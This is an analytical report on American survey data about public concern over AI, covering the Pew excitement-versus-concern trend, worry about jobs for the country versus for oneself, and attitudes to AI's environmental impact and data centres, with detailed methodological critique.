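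*Why Panel Surveys?* (Pforr and Schröder, 2016) recommends fresh samples for researchers who only want to follow a population's average, because people drop out of panels and earlier interviews can change later answers. For example, a respondent who had never thought about data centres before March might have started to notice news about them because of the survey. Evidence on this effect is mixed. *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche, 2017) found it in at least some items, while *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Pew Research Center, 2021) concluded that it added no significant error to estimates from Pew's own panel. Over four months, with 93% of people returning, the gain in precision seems worth the risk.

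### What an index of the four harms would need

Averaging the four published net scores gives −43. The European Commission similarly averages the balances of several questions to build its confidence indicators. But it chooses questions that are closely related to something it can check them against, such as industrial production, and there is no such measure for concern about AI.

An average of published figures also doesn't show how individuals answered. The four negative shares add up to 223%, so the average person expects about 2.2 of the four harms, but the share who expect all four could be anywhere from zero to 48%.

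To give each person a score, researchers need that person's answers to all four items. Only the 1,241 people who took part in both waves could have answered all four, because mental health was on the spring questionnaire and the other three harms were on the summer one. Researchers would also need new weights for this smaller group and the individual records, which the published tables do not contain.

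The researchers could then score each answer from 1 (very positive) to 5 (very negative) and take the average. Suppose Helen answers 4 on jobs, 2 on privacy and 4 on the environment, and is not sure about mental health. Her score is 3.33 if they average the three answers she gave, or 3.25 if they count "not sure" as the midpoint. They could also exclude her. Based on the published shares, between 15% and 44% of people would have at least one "not sure" among their four answers, so excluding them could remove a large part of the sample, and disproportionately remove older people and non-users.

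The four-month gap is harder to deal with. Pforr and Schröder warn that spreading questions over several waves can cause problems when answers may change between waves. A score that combined a person's March answer on mental health with their July answer on jobs might not describe what they thought in either month.

The gap would also weaken the correlations between mental health and the other items. Suppose each pair of the four items would correlate at 0.5 if people answered them together, but the delay reduces the three correlations with mental health to 0.4. Cronbach's alpha would fall only from 0.80 to 0.77, but a factor analysis might make mental health look like a partly separate worry, even though only the date of the question differed.

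Researchers could avoid the problem by leaving out mental health and building a three-item index from the summer wave, which would cover all 1,320 respondents. An index covering all four harms would require the centre to put the items in the same questionnaire. The centre would then have to repeat them in a later wave to show whether the score had changed.

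## Pew's single question: more concerned or more excited

The Annenberg centre has asked about each of the four harms only once, whereas Pew Research Center has asked one general question about AI in six surveys since 2021. The answers form the best-known American trend on public concern about AI. Respondents say how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. According to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), some respondents get the first two options in reverse order, but "equally" always comes last.

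| Survey | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Net score (excited minus concerned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | −19 |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | −23 |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | −42 |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | −40 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | −40 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | −43 |

Almost all the change came between December 2022 and August 2023, when the "more concerned" share rose by 14 points in under eight months. The four figures since then are within two points of one another. Differences that small could be chance, since the margin of error on a change between two of these surveys is roughly 2.5 points. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, write that Americans "have become increasingly worried" about AI over the years. That is true of 2021 to 2026 as a whole, but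 not of adults overall since 2023.

The question compares two feelings and doesn't measure the strength of either. If a man's worry about AI stays at 6 out of 10 while his excitement falls from 6 to 3, he moves from "equally" to "more concerned" without becoming more worried. The "more excited" share halved over the five years, so some of the trend may reflect fading enthusiasm. The middle answer is as ambiguous as the middle answer in the Annenberg survey.

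### The American Trends Panel

Pew recruits its panel by mailing a random sample of home addresses and asking the adult with the next birthday in each household to take part. Members usually answer surveys online, though a few do so by telephone, and receive $5 to $20 per survey. In June 2026, Pew sampled 4,069 members and 3,488 took part, a response rate of 86%.

That rate leaves out everyone who never joined or later dropped out. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), 12% of people responded to the recruitment surveys, 74% of those Pew then invited agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active. Multiplying these three rates by the first gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

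Random selection doesn't guarantee a typical sample. Pew weights the answers by age, education, race, party, religion, past vote and several other traits, including how often people use the internet, which is plausibly related to their views on AI. Still, in the 2021 comparison of six samples, Pew found that all three probability-based panels, including its own, overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points. People who vote are evidently more willing to answer surveys.

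Pew allowed no telephone interviews between October 2016 and June 2024, so the later figures come from a slightly different method. This can hardly have affected the trend, because only 126 of the 3,488 respondents in 2026 answered by telephone. Even if they were 20 percentage points more likely than the rest to be concerned, the overall concerned share would change by less than one point.

### A different description of AI in 2021

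In 2021, respondents first read a short explanation that "artificial intelligence computer programs" learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. The question that followed used that phrase instead of "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew reports the 2021 and later results as one trend and gives the 2021 wording in a footnote.

The explanation could have influenced answers in either direction. Recognising pictures sounds harmless, but the reference to tasks that humans do could make people think of job losses. When Pew dropped the explanation in 2022, the "more concerned" share was only one point higher than the year before. The simplest interpretation is that the wording made little difference, although dropping the explanation could also have offset a real change in opinion during the year.

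Starting the series in 2022 avoids the problem and hardly changes the main finding, since concern then rises 14 points instead of 15. The starting year matters more for excitement, which falls six points when measured from 2022 and nine when measured from 2021.

### Younger adults and Democrats became more concerned

The total has stayed flat since 2023 because different age groups moved in opposite directions. The table shows the share of each group who were more concerned than excited.

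| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among people under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park discuss the rise among young adults at length but don't mention the fall. In 2023 the older group was 17 points more concerned than the younger one, and by 2026 it was 8 points less concerned.

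Both changes are probably too large to be due to chance. If 500 of the respondents in 2026 were under 30, the margin of error for that group would be nearly 5 points, and the margin for a change between two such samples would be nearly 7. Smaller changes, such as the drop from 42% to 39% in 2024, may be due to chance. The groups also consist partly of different people each time, since about a quarter of those aged 18 to 29 in 2026 were under 18 in 2023.

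Republicans were the more concerned party by about 15 points in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that the gap had closed by June 2025. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, to 50%.

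A year later Democrats were ahead, by 56% to 49%. The margin of error on that seven-point gap is just under four points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Partisans may judge AI partly by which politicians promote it, and a Republican president took office in January 2025, but the question can't test this explanation. The shifts by age and party may also overlap, since younger Americans lean Democratic.

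### One answer for many possible harms

Pew's question gives a longer trend than any of the surveys that ask Americans about the four harms separately. But it doesn't show which of the four harms, if any, led to a person's answer. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control would probably choose "more concerned". Someone who has worries but also likes some uses of AI might choose "equally".

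People's own explanations suggest that much of the concern is about harms other than mental health, privacy, climate and jobs. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. When asked to explain a high risk rating in their own words, respondents most often mentioned the weakening of human skills and connections. Loss of connection overlaps with mental health, but a decline in people's ability to think for themselves fits none of the four harms.

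The trend also does not simply follow fears about jobs. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people aged 50 to 64 who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 69% to 72%, while the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 56% to 47%.

The words "in daily life" may also affect which harms people consider. They bring to mind chatbots and phone assistants more readily than a data centre in another state, so concern about the climate may influence the answers less than concern about privacy does.

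The August 2024 data that Rafe and colleagues analysed include a general question about excitement and concern as well as questions about six specific worries. Researchers could use these data to check whether worry about personal information or about jobs better predicts a "more concerned" answer, though a pattern found in 2024 wouldn't explain why concern jumped in 2023.

### Five surveys with different questions

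Pew's trend is based on one question, so the wording could account for its pessimism. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) checked this by comparing Pew's results with those of four other US surveys. All five surveys used probability samples, with results weighted to match the adult population.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | How the pollster reached them |
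|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Calls to random telephone numbers |
| Gallup and Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Panel |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Panel |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Panel |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Panel |

In every survey, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the question. Pew and Gallup both offered a middle answer, and 9% of respondents in each survey chose the positive answer. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% said more good.

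The negative shares are much closer, at 52% for Pew and 55% for Quinnipiac. If the middle option were the only difference between the surveys, most people who chose it in Pew's survey would have to lean positive. That is plausible, since someone with mixed feelings about AI may still expect it to do more good than harm. But Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about effects, three months apart and mostly by different methods. To measure the effect of the middle option alone, a pollster would have to offer it to a random half of one sample.

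The net score is −43 in Pew's survey and −21 in Quinnipiac's. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Americans lean negative, but not of how far they lean. Roser also notes that concerned people outnumbered excited people by about two to one in Pew's 2021 survey and by more than five to one in 2026. This ratio is sensitive to small changes in the excited share. If 11% rather than 9% had been more excited in 2026, the ratio would have been below five to one.

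Strong opinions are also mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Roser is less careful with another Quinnipiac question, from September 2026, about whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight percent of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and Roser concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. But the question presented the threat as possible, and respondents stated only how concerned they were about it. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it.

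### Why Roser left out opt-in polls

Roser excluded opt-in polls because anyone can sign up for them, which can make the results very biased. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, for example, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". When Pew put the same statement to its own panel a month later, 3% of that age group agreed.

Pew had repeated five of the poll's questions with the same wording and format, so wording can't explain the difference. Another of the five showed a similar gap: 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion in the opt-in poll and 23% in Pew's survey. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* attributes such gaps to "bogus respondents" who pose as young adults to earn rewards. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of respondents who claimed to be under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

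Errors of this kind matter most for rare answers. If 3% of genuine young respondents agree with a statement and every bogus one does, a sample that is 17.5% bogus will show 20% agreeing. If the same sample answered Pew's question about AI, with the bogus respondents split evenly between "more excited" and "more concerned", a true figure of 55% concerned would become 54%, but 11% excited would become 18%.

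Sides (2024) argues in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* that accuracy varies by topic and group, which is one reason not to dismiss every opt-in poll. Sides points out that opt-in polls did better than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election, and that YouGov, which ran the Holocaust poll, is among the better opt-in firms. Pew Research Center's methods chief partly agrees in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, saying that the two kinds of poll may give similar results when measuring the opinion of all adults.

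Opt-in samples are much less accurate for young adults than for adults overall. Pew Research Center compared survey answers with reliable official figures and found an average error of 5.8 points in opt-in samples and 2.6 points in probability-based panels. For people aged 18 to 29, the errors were 11.2 and 3.6 points, based on a slightly shorter set of figures. An opt-in poll might therefore give a fair estimate of national concern about AI but a poor estimate of the rise in concern among young adults.

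Opt-in polls can still correctly show which group is more worried. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. That gap is far wider than Pew's, perhaps partly because the question is different, but Democrats were more worried in both polls.

Bogus answers can skew survey results in one direction. Pew Research Center (2020) found that 4 to 7% of respondents from widely used opt-in sources were bogus, and that they tended to pick positive answers. Bogus respondents also favour answers near the top of a list. Mercer varied the order of the options for 13 questions and found that putting an answer first raised its share by an average of 7 points, or 11 among respondents who said they were under 30. In an opt-in version of Pew's AI question, swapping the first two answers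 would spread this effect between "excited" and "concerned", but "equally" would probably lose support because it always comes last.

Removing dishonest respondents is difficult. Trap questions cut the average order effect in Mercer's test from 7 points to 3. Matching respondents to voter records raised it to 9, because it removed many honest people who didn't want to give their name and address. AI makes large-scale cheating easier. Pew's methods chief calculates that someone with five bots, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel who answered with AI would earn about $22.

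The UK tracker may have the same problem with bogus respondents, because its online sample came through Cint's marketplace, as Mercer's did. It may have fewer of them, though, since the country, the quotas and perhaps the quality checks were different.

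## Jobs: worry for the country and worry for oneself

Quinnipiac University's telephone polls measure worry about jobs separately from other worries, which Pew's general question can't do. They also distinguish the country's jobs from the respondent's own. Interviewers ask all adults whether "advancements in AI are likely to lead to" a decrease or an increase in "the number of job opportunities for people", or won't make much difference. They ask people with jobs, "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete?"

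In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,397 adults answered the question about the country, and the 800 who were employed answered the one about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll of the same title, the numbers were 1,562 and 867. The 2023 figure below comes from a trend table published by Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

| Poll | Expect fewer job opportunities (all adults) | Very or somewhat concerned about own job (employed adults) |
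|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | No figure | 24% |
| April 2025 | 56% | 21% |
| March 2026 | 70% | 30% |

Both rises since 2025 are too large to be due to chance. Quinnipiac's published margins of error for 2025 leave out the design effect. If we allow for it, the margin of error on the change is about 4.5 points for worry about the country and 6 points for worry about people's own jobs.

Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor who works on the poll, called the gap between the two answers the "Workforce Paradox" in 2025, when it was 35 points. The gap is now 40 points, but the questions differ in more than whose job is at stake. Respondents predict whether job opportunities will decrease, but they report how concerned they are about their own job becoming obsolete. A 2% fall in vacancies would count as a decrease in opportunities, whereas a job becomes obsolete only if nobody needs it done any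 more. A translator who expects AI to halve her pay could still say she isn't concerned about obsolescence. The difference in who answers each question matters less, because workers' expectations are close to those of adults as a whole, with 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expecting fewer opportunities.

### Forecasts for the country

Pew asks whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the United States "over the next 20 years", and respondents can also say they are not sure. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, or from about 77% to about 83% if people who were not sure are excluded. The share expecting more jobs was 5% both times. McClain and Park describe the change as rising "worry over job loss", but Pew asked for a forecast, not how worried people were.

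According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. Some people who expect fewer jobs evidently still expect economic growth. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, describes an October survey of more than 7,300 adults in which people expected AI to expand the economy but not employment.

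Gallup and Quinnipiac differ on whether young adults are more pessimistic about jobs than other adults. In Gallup's survey, 75% of people aged 18 to 29 expected fewer jobs, which is below the national average. In Quinnipiac's, 81% of Generation Z (adults born from 1997 onwards) expected fewer opportunities, more than in any other generation. The age groups are almost the same, and the surveys were less than two months apart. The wording may explain the difference, since "job opportunities" could make a 22-year-old think of looking for a first job, while "the number of U.S. jobs" sounds more like an economic statistic.

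### Workers or all adults

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked survey respondents how worried they were "that you could lose your job or see your hours reduced" because of AI. Twenty-nine percent were worried, 41% were not, and 30% said they were not working. Excluding people who were not working, the worried share is 41% (29/70).

| Group | Worried, as a share of all adults | Worried, as a share of workers |
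|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 29% | 41% |
| Aged 18–29 | 29% | 33% |
| Aged 30–49 | 44% | 48% |
| Aged 50–64 | 28% | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 8% | about 30% |
| Did not use AI in the past month | 26% | 46% |
| Used it many times or almost daily | 31% | 42% |

Very few people aged 65 and over seem to worry about their own jobs, but the share is higher when retired people are excluded. Excluding people who don't work, who make up 43% of non-users, also reverses the order of non-users and heavy users, so that non-users appear more worried. This shows how much the comparison depends on who is counted, but it is not good evidence that non-users worry more, because only about 110 of them had jobs and their figure has a margin of error of around 12 points.

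Surveys can also appear to agree because their percentages have different bases. Annenberg's 29% is a share of all adults, while Quinnipiac's 30% is a share of workers, who made up 63% of its sample. Quinnipiac's figure is equivalent to about 19% of all adults. Among workers, Annenberg found clearly more worry, at 41% against 30%. Its question includes reduced hours, which are less severe and more likely than obsolescence. Some people may also find it easier to admit to worry on a screen than to an interviewer.

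*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Among those in work, 37% think AI is at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years. The figure is 32% for the whole sample, which includes 1,128 people outside the workforce who did not answer the question.

For most purposes, workers are the better base for a question about one's own job, but this base leaves out anyone who has lost a job to AI and not found another. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports that about 3% of workers have lost a job because of AI, based on a poll of 1,250 employed adults. The poll excluded people still looking for work, so the true share is probably higher.

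Gallup's longest series also covers workers, although its question is about technology in general. The share worried that technology could make their job obsolete rose from 13% in 2017 (Gallup) to 22% in 2023 (Axios, *New office lingo*, 2023). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) gives the newest figure as 27%, seven points higher than a year earlier. Worry about one's own job is rising in both series, but it started from a much lower level than pessimism about the country.

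### Why the two answers differ

Time horizons could account for part of the gap. Helen, the invented payroll clerk, is 52. She could expect far fewer jobs in twenty years but not worry about her own, because she will have retired by then.

However, a gap remains when both questions cover the same period. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans believe the threat of job automation is real* (2016) describes a Pew survey of 2,000 adults in which 65% expected that within 50 years robots and computers would do much of the work that humans do, while 80% expected their own occupation still to exist then.

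UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on whether the expected timing of AI's arrival affects worry about job loss. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no date. If people feel safe because the threat seems distant, the 2026 forecast should have worried them most. But only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because it was easier to believe. The experiment shows that an early date in a short text does little to alarm people. It is weaker evidence on whether people worry more when they think the threat is near, since readers who dismissed the 2026 date still thought it was far away.

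Both answers may also be accurate. Suppose AI eliminates ten of every hundred jobs and everyone knows which ten. All hundred workers would correctly forecast fewer jobs, but only ten would worry about their own. Ford (2026) argues formally in *Substance or Spectacle?* that a gap between the two answers can't prove bias unless researchers know each worker's true risk, which nobody yet knows.

Workers as a group have sometimes been about right in judging their risk of being replaced by machines. *Debating the Future of Work* cites a German government survey in which 13% of employees thought a machine would probably replace them, close to a separate estimate that 12% of German jobs were at risk. But low-skilled workers, whose jobs were at greater risk, were not correspondingly more worried. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) cites research by Lergetporer and colleagues, who found that workers underestimated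 how easily machines could do their jobs and changed their training plans when they learned more. This finding is better evidence of misplaced confidence than a poll's gap between worry for the country and worry for oneself, because it compares workers' beliefs with an outside estimate.

Psychologists have long found that people think bad events are less likely to happen to them than to others, a tendency known as unrealistic optimism. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* reports Polish research in which people placed AI's risks further and further from themselves and those close to them. *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment* (Barrera Jimenez, Arroyo Barriguete and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of this optimism. Workers may think AI will affect other people's jobs more than their own, or that it will affect their own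 just as much but more favorably. Researchers can't distinguish between the two using Quinnipiac's questions.

Jacobs combined several answers into separate scores for personal and societal threat and found that British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves. Workers in Denmark and especially India thought the opposite. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because the societal one includes national politics and half of the personal one concerns the respondent's industry. Jacobs also warns that the Indian sample is unusually urban and educated. Still, the Danish result suggests that not everyone automatically regards themselves as safer than others.

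News coverage is another candidate. Ford argues that reports about AI usually describe mass job losses, while few workers can picture what it would do to their own tasks. To test this, Ford reanalysed a Pew survey from December 2022 that asked workers about AI's impact over twenty years, on workers generally and on themselves. Among the roughly 5,100 with a view on both, 71% expected a major impact on workers generally and 40% on themselves. The wording and the period were the same for both answers, so this 31-point gap is a better estimate than Quinnipiac's 40. (A "major impact" need not be a bad one, although Ford calls these answers concern.)

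Ford reasoned that if the personal threat is merely hard to imagine, using AI should make it more vivid. Among light users, those who expected a major impact on workers generally were 39 percentage points more likely than other light users to expect a major impact on themselves. Among heavy users, the difference was 51 points. The difference would have been smaller among heavy users if they had talked themselves into feeling safe, and the same in both groups if people were optimistic out of fixed habit.

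The result fits Ford's explanation, but the measure of use is a serious weakness. ChatGPT was less than three weeks old at the time, yet 35% of these workers counted as heavy users, meaning they used AI at least several times a day. Most of them must have been thinking of tools such as phone assistants and online recommendations, and using those teaches people little about what AI could do to their jobs. Ford also controlled for industry but not occupation, so heavy users may have had jobs that AI really was more likely to change. The analysis also didn't measure how much news the workers followed.

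*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) reports that staff in a pilot at a US state transport department became less concerned about accuracy and privacy after using AI, but more concerned about jobs and skills. The study put jobs and skills in one category, so some of the increase may reflect worry about losing skills rather than jobs.

### Does worry follow exposure?

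Researchers measure an occupation's exposure to AI by how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* linked such a measure to four waves of Gallup surveys of US workers between 2023 and early 2026. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to fear losing their jobs within five years, and this gap began to widen in early 2026. Frequent users of AI were also more than twice as likely as occasional users to have this fear.

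Exposure explains only part of the worry. About 19% of workers thought their job was somewhat or very likely to disappear, but those who strongly agreed that they felt respected at work, or that their employer cared about their wellbeing, were six to seven percentage points less likely to think so. Two accountants with the same tasks can therefore give different answers because one has a better manager. Being treated well might make workers feel safer without making their jobs safer, though good employers may also be less inclined to cut staff.

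Broader comparisons show a similar pattern. In Jacobs' survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was likely to replace them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Jacobs says this is in "complete alignment" with evidence on which work AI can do, but that is too strong for a comparison of two very broad groups. The Indian sample may also inflate the difference, since it was 84% white-collar and unusually worried about automation. Quinnipiac's figures for the United States alone are 32% for white-collar workers and 22% for blue-collar workers, a difference only just larger than chance could produce. In both groups, 9% were *very* concerned.

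Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI may be right not to worry about losing them. The exposure index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) identifies tasks that AI could plausibly complete in half the time at the same quality, and its creators say it does not predict job loss. If AI halves the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract, the firm might dismiss lawyers or draft more contracts.

### An item that says only "job displacement"

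The phrase "job displacement" could refer to the respondent's own job or to other people's. Retired people and students can answer as easily as workers, and when the item appears in a list of AI's effects on society, most people will presumably think of jobs in general. A concern index that includes this item therefore mainly measures concern for society, as does the index built from the UK tracker.

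Quinnipiac's results show how much the choice matters when researchers compare groups.

| Group | Expect fewer job opportunities (all adults) | Concerned about own job (employed adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation Z | 81% | 26% |
| Millennials | 71% | 34% |
| Generation X | 67% | 25% |
| Baby boomers | 66% | 35% |
| Democrats | 78% | 24% |
| Republicans | 61% | 26% |
| Women | 74% | 39% |
| Men | 65% | 23% |

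Democrats are 17 points more pessimistic than Republicans about the country's jobs but no more concerned about their own. An index that includes a question about the country's jobs would therefore probably reflect some of this political difference, while one that instead includes a question about respondents' own jobs would not. The gap between women and men is wider for their own jobs (16 points) than for the country's (nine points). Generation Z is the most pessimistic generation about the country's jobs but among the least concerned about its own, although the generational figures for workers come from small samples.

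Replacing the societal question with a personal one would create a different problem, because 30% of Annenberg's respondents had no job. Researchers could drop these respondents, but the index would then measure only workers' concern. Scoring them as unconcerned would misclassify people such as a retiree who fears for his grandchildren's job prospects. It would be better to ask both questions and keep the scores separate, as Jacobs does.

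## Climate: emissions, data centres and electricity bills

Poll questions about AI and climate cover a wider range of subjects than those about AI and jobs. Pollsters ask about carbon emissions, local water, power cuts and household bills. A respondent can worry about one of these without the others, and the question behind the best-known American result doesn't mention any of them.

### More concern about AI than about meat or flying

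AP-NORC (2025), a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 3,154 US adults between 2 and 18 September 2025. It asked how concerned they were about "the environmental impacts of each of the following industries" and listed four industries in random order.

| Industry | Extremely or very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Not very or not at all concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
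| Artificial intelligence | 41% | 30% | 27% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 29% | 27% | 43% |
| Meat production | 29% | 36% | 34% |
| Air travel | 23% | 41% | 34% |

The same people rated all four industries, so AI's 12-point lead is far too large to be due to chance. Including people who were "somewhat concerned" shrinks its lead over meat and air travel to about seven points. AI stands out mainly for intense concern, with 24% "extremely" concerned about it, compared with 11% for meat.

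AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) combined a probability-based panel with a non-probability one, so its published margin of error of 2.4 points depends partly on assumptions. The question came late in a long questionnaire about climate change, after items on floods, carbon fees and electric cars. That may have raised concern about all four industries, but it hardly explains why AI ranked highest.

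The University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute (EPIC), which paid for the survey, announced that Americans were more concerned about AI's environmental impact than about "other threats". That claim is too broad, because the survey listed only three other industries and left out coal, oil and cars.

### Knowledge, novelty or dislike

AI would probably not have come first if respondents had ranked the industries by their effect on the climate. Fortune (2026) cites a projection from a Cornell University study that AI's growth will produce 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2030. The US government estimates that aircraft emit well over 100 million tonnes a year, and livestock the equivalent of more than 200 million.

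The answers aren't necessarily mistaken, because "environmental impacts" can include water and land, and respondents may reasonably worry more about a fast-growing industry than about a larger, stable one. Data centres use about 4.4% of US electricity, up from 1.9% a few years earlier, though much of that isn't for AI.

Some evidence suggests that better-informed people worry more. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports high concern among 45% of college graduates and 25% of those who had not finished high school. In a Pew Research Center survey from January 2026, 63% of people who had heard a lot about data centres called them mostly bad for the environment, compared with 48% of those who had heard a little. But those who had heard a lot were also more negative about data centres' effects on local jobs (26% to 16%) and tax revenue (23% to 13%).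 Hearing more about data centres evidently goes with a worse opinion of them in general, but it isn't the same as knowing what they emit. A pollster could test that knowledge directly by asking people to rank the four industries by emissions.

Novelty can't be the whole explanation either, since cryptocurrency is also new and 43% were unconcerned about it. News coverage is a more plausible explanation. EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* reports that high concern about AI reached 53% in the 2026 poll, and 60% among young Americans, up from 38%. High concern did not rise significantly for any of the other industries.

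General dislike of AI probably contributes to concern about its environmental impact. In the 2025 survey, 44% expected AI to do more to hurt than to help society, 36% expected this for the economy and 33% for the environment. Someone who thinks AI is bad for society may also say it is bad for the environment without having thought much about electricity. Individual records could show whether concern about AI's impact goes mostly with concern about meat and flying, which would suggest that the item measures an environmental attitude, or with the expectation that AI will hurt society, which would make it closer to a measure of general opinion of AI.

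### Emissions, water, bills and AI's possible help

| Subject | What the pollster asked about | Result | Someone whose answer here could differ from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's environmental footprint | "Environmental impacts" of the AI industry (AP-NORC, 2025) | 41% extremely or very concerned | A woman who follows climate news and has solar panels and low bills |
| Local water and power | Data centres' effect on water supplies and power cuts (EPIC, 2026) | 57% and 53% very concerned | A farmer with a failing well who doubts that humans are warming the planet |
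| Household bills | AI's impact on "household utility costs" (Annenberg, spring 2026) | 38% expect a negative impact | A pensioner who wants cheap electricity, from coal if need be |
| AI as a help | Whether AI will do "more to help or more to hurt" the environment (AP-NORC, 2025) | 18% help, 33% hurt | A battery researcher who expects AI to speed up her work but dislikes how much power it uses |

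Hardly any of these questions covers carbon emissions alone. The UK tracker comes close with its option on AI's energy demands, but that option refers to harm to "the environment".

In response to two AP-NORC questions, 72% of adults were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact, but only 33% expected AI to do the environment more harm than good over the next ten years. At least 39% were concerned without expecting net harm. Some of them were presumably among the 24% who were not sure, and others may think that AI's benefits will make up for its electricity use. The UK tracker's favourable result for "monitoring climate change" covers only the benefits, not the electricity use.

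Answers also differ when the question stem stays the same. Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026) gives net scores for how Americans think the rise of AI will affect "the environment and climate change" (−16), energy prices (−16), air pollution (−10) and drinking water (−9). Climate Power is a campaign group, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but that matters less when comparing answers within the same set of questions.

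### Who gets the blame for the electricity bill

In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 38% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs, 14% a positive one and 22% an equal mix. Another 26% were not sure, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Excluding those who were not sure, the negative share is about 51%.

The item doesn't mention data centres, so respondents have to make the connection to electricity demand themselves, and some may think of smart thermostats instead. Echelon Insights' *April 2026 Consumer Omnibus Questionnaire* (2026) asked 2,012 adults what a new data centre in their state would do to "home energy costs". Forty-four percent expected harm and only 16% were unsure. The two items use different answer scales, but mentioning a data centre probably helped respondents form a view.

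The question format matters even more when pollsters ask who is to blame for past increases in bills. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 189* (2026) surveyed 3,524 adults in March, and 43% called data centres a major reason for rising power bills, according to TechYes' *43 percent of Americans blame data centers* (2026). In a poll of registered voters for The Center Square (2026) the same month, 15% blamed AI data centres, 22% said companies were using the data centres as an excuse to raise profits, and 27% blamed general inflation. Respondents to that poll seem to have been allowed only one answer, which would explain much of the gap between its 15% and Pew's 43%.

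None of these figures measures concern about the climate, because a data centre can raise household bills just as much if it runs on wind power. The figures also don't show that data centres have raised bills, and E&E News calls the evidence on that mixed.

### Opposition to a data centre nearby

Annenberg also asked in both waves whether people would oppose or support "the construction of new data centers in your area". Opposition rose from 49% in early spring to 61% in summer. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, it rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), so a change in who took part can't explain the increase. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%, which accounts for the whole increase. The Annenberg Public Policy Center notes that by the time it published the results, protests were under way in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits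 for large data centres.

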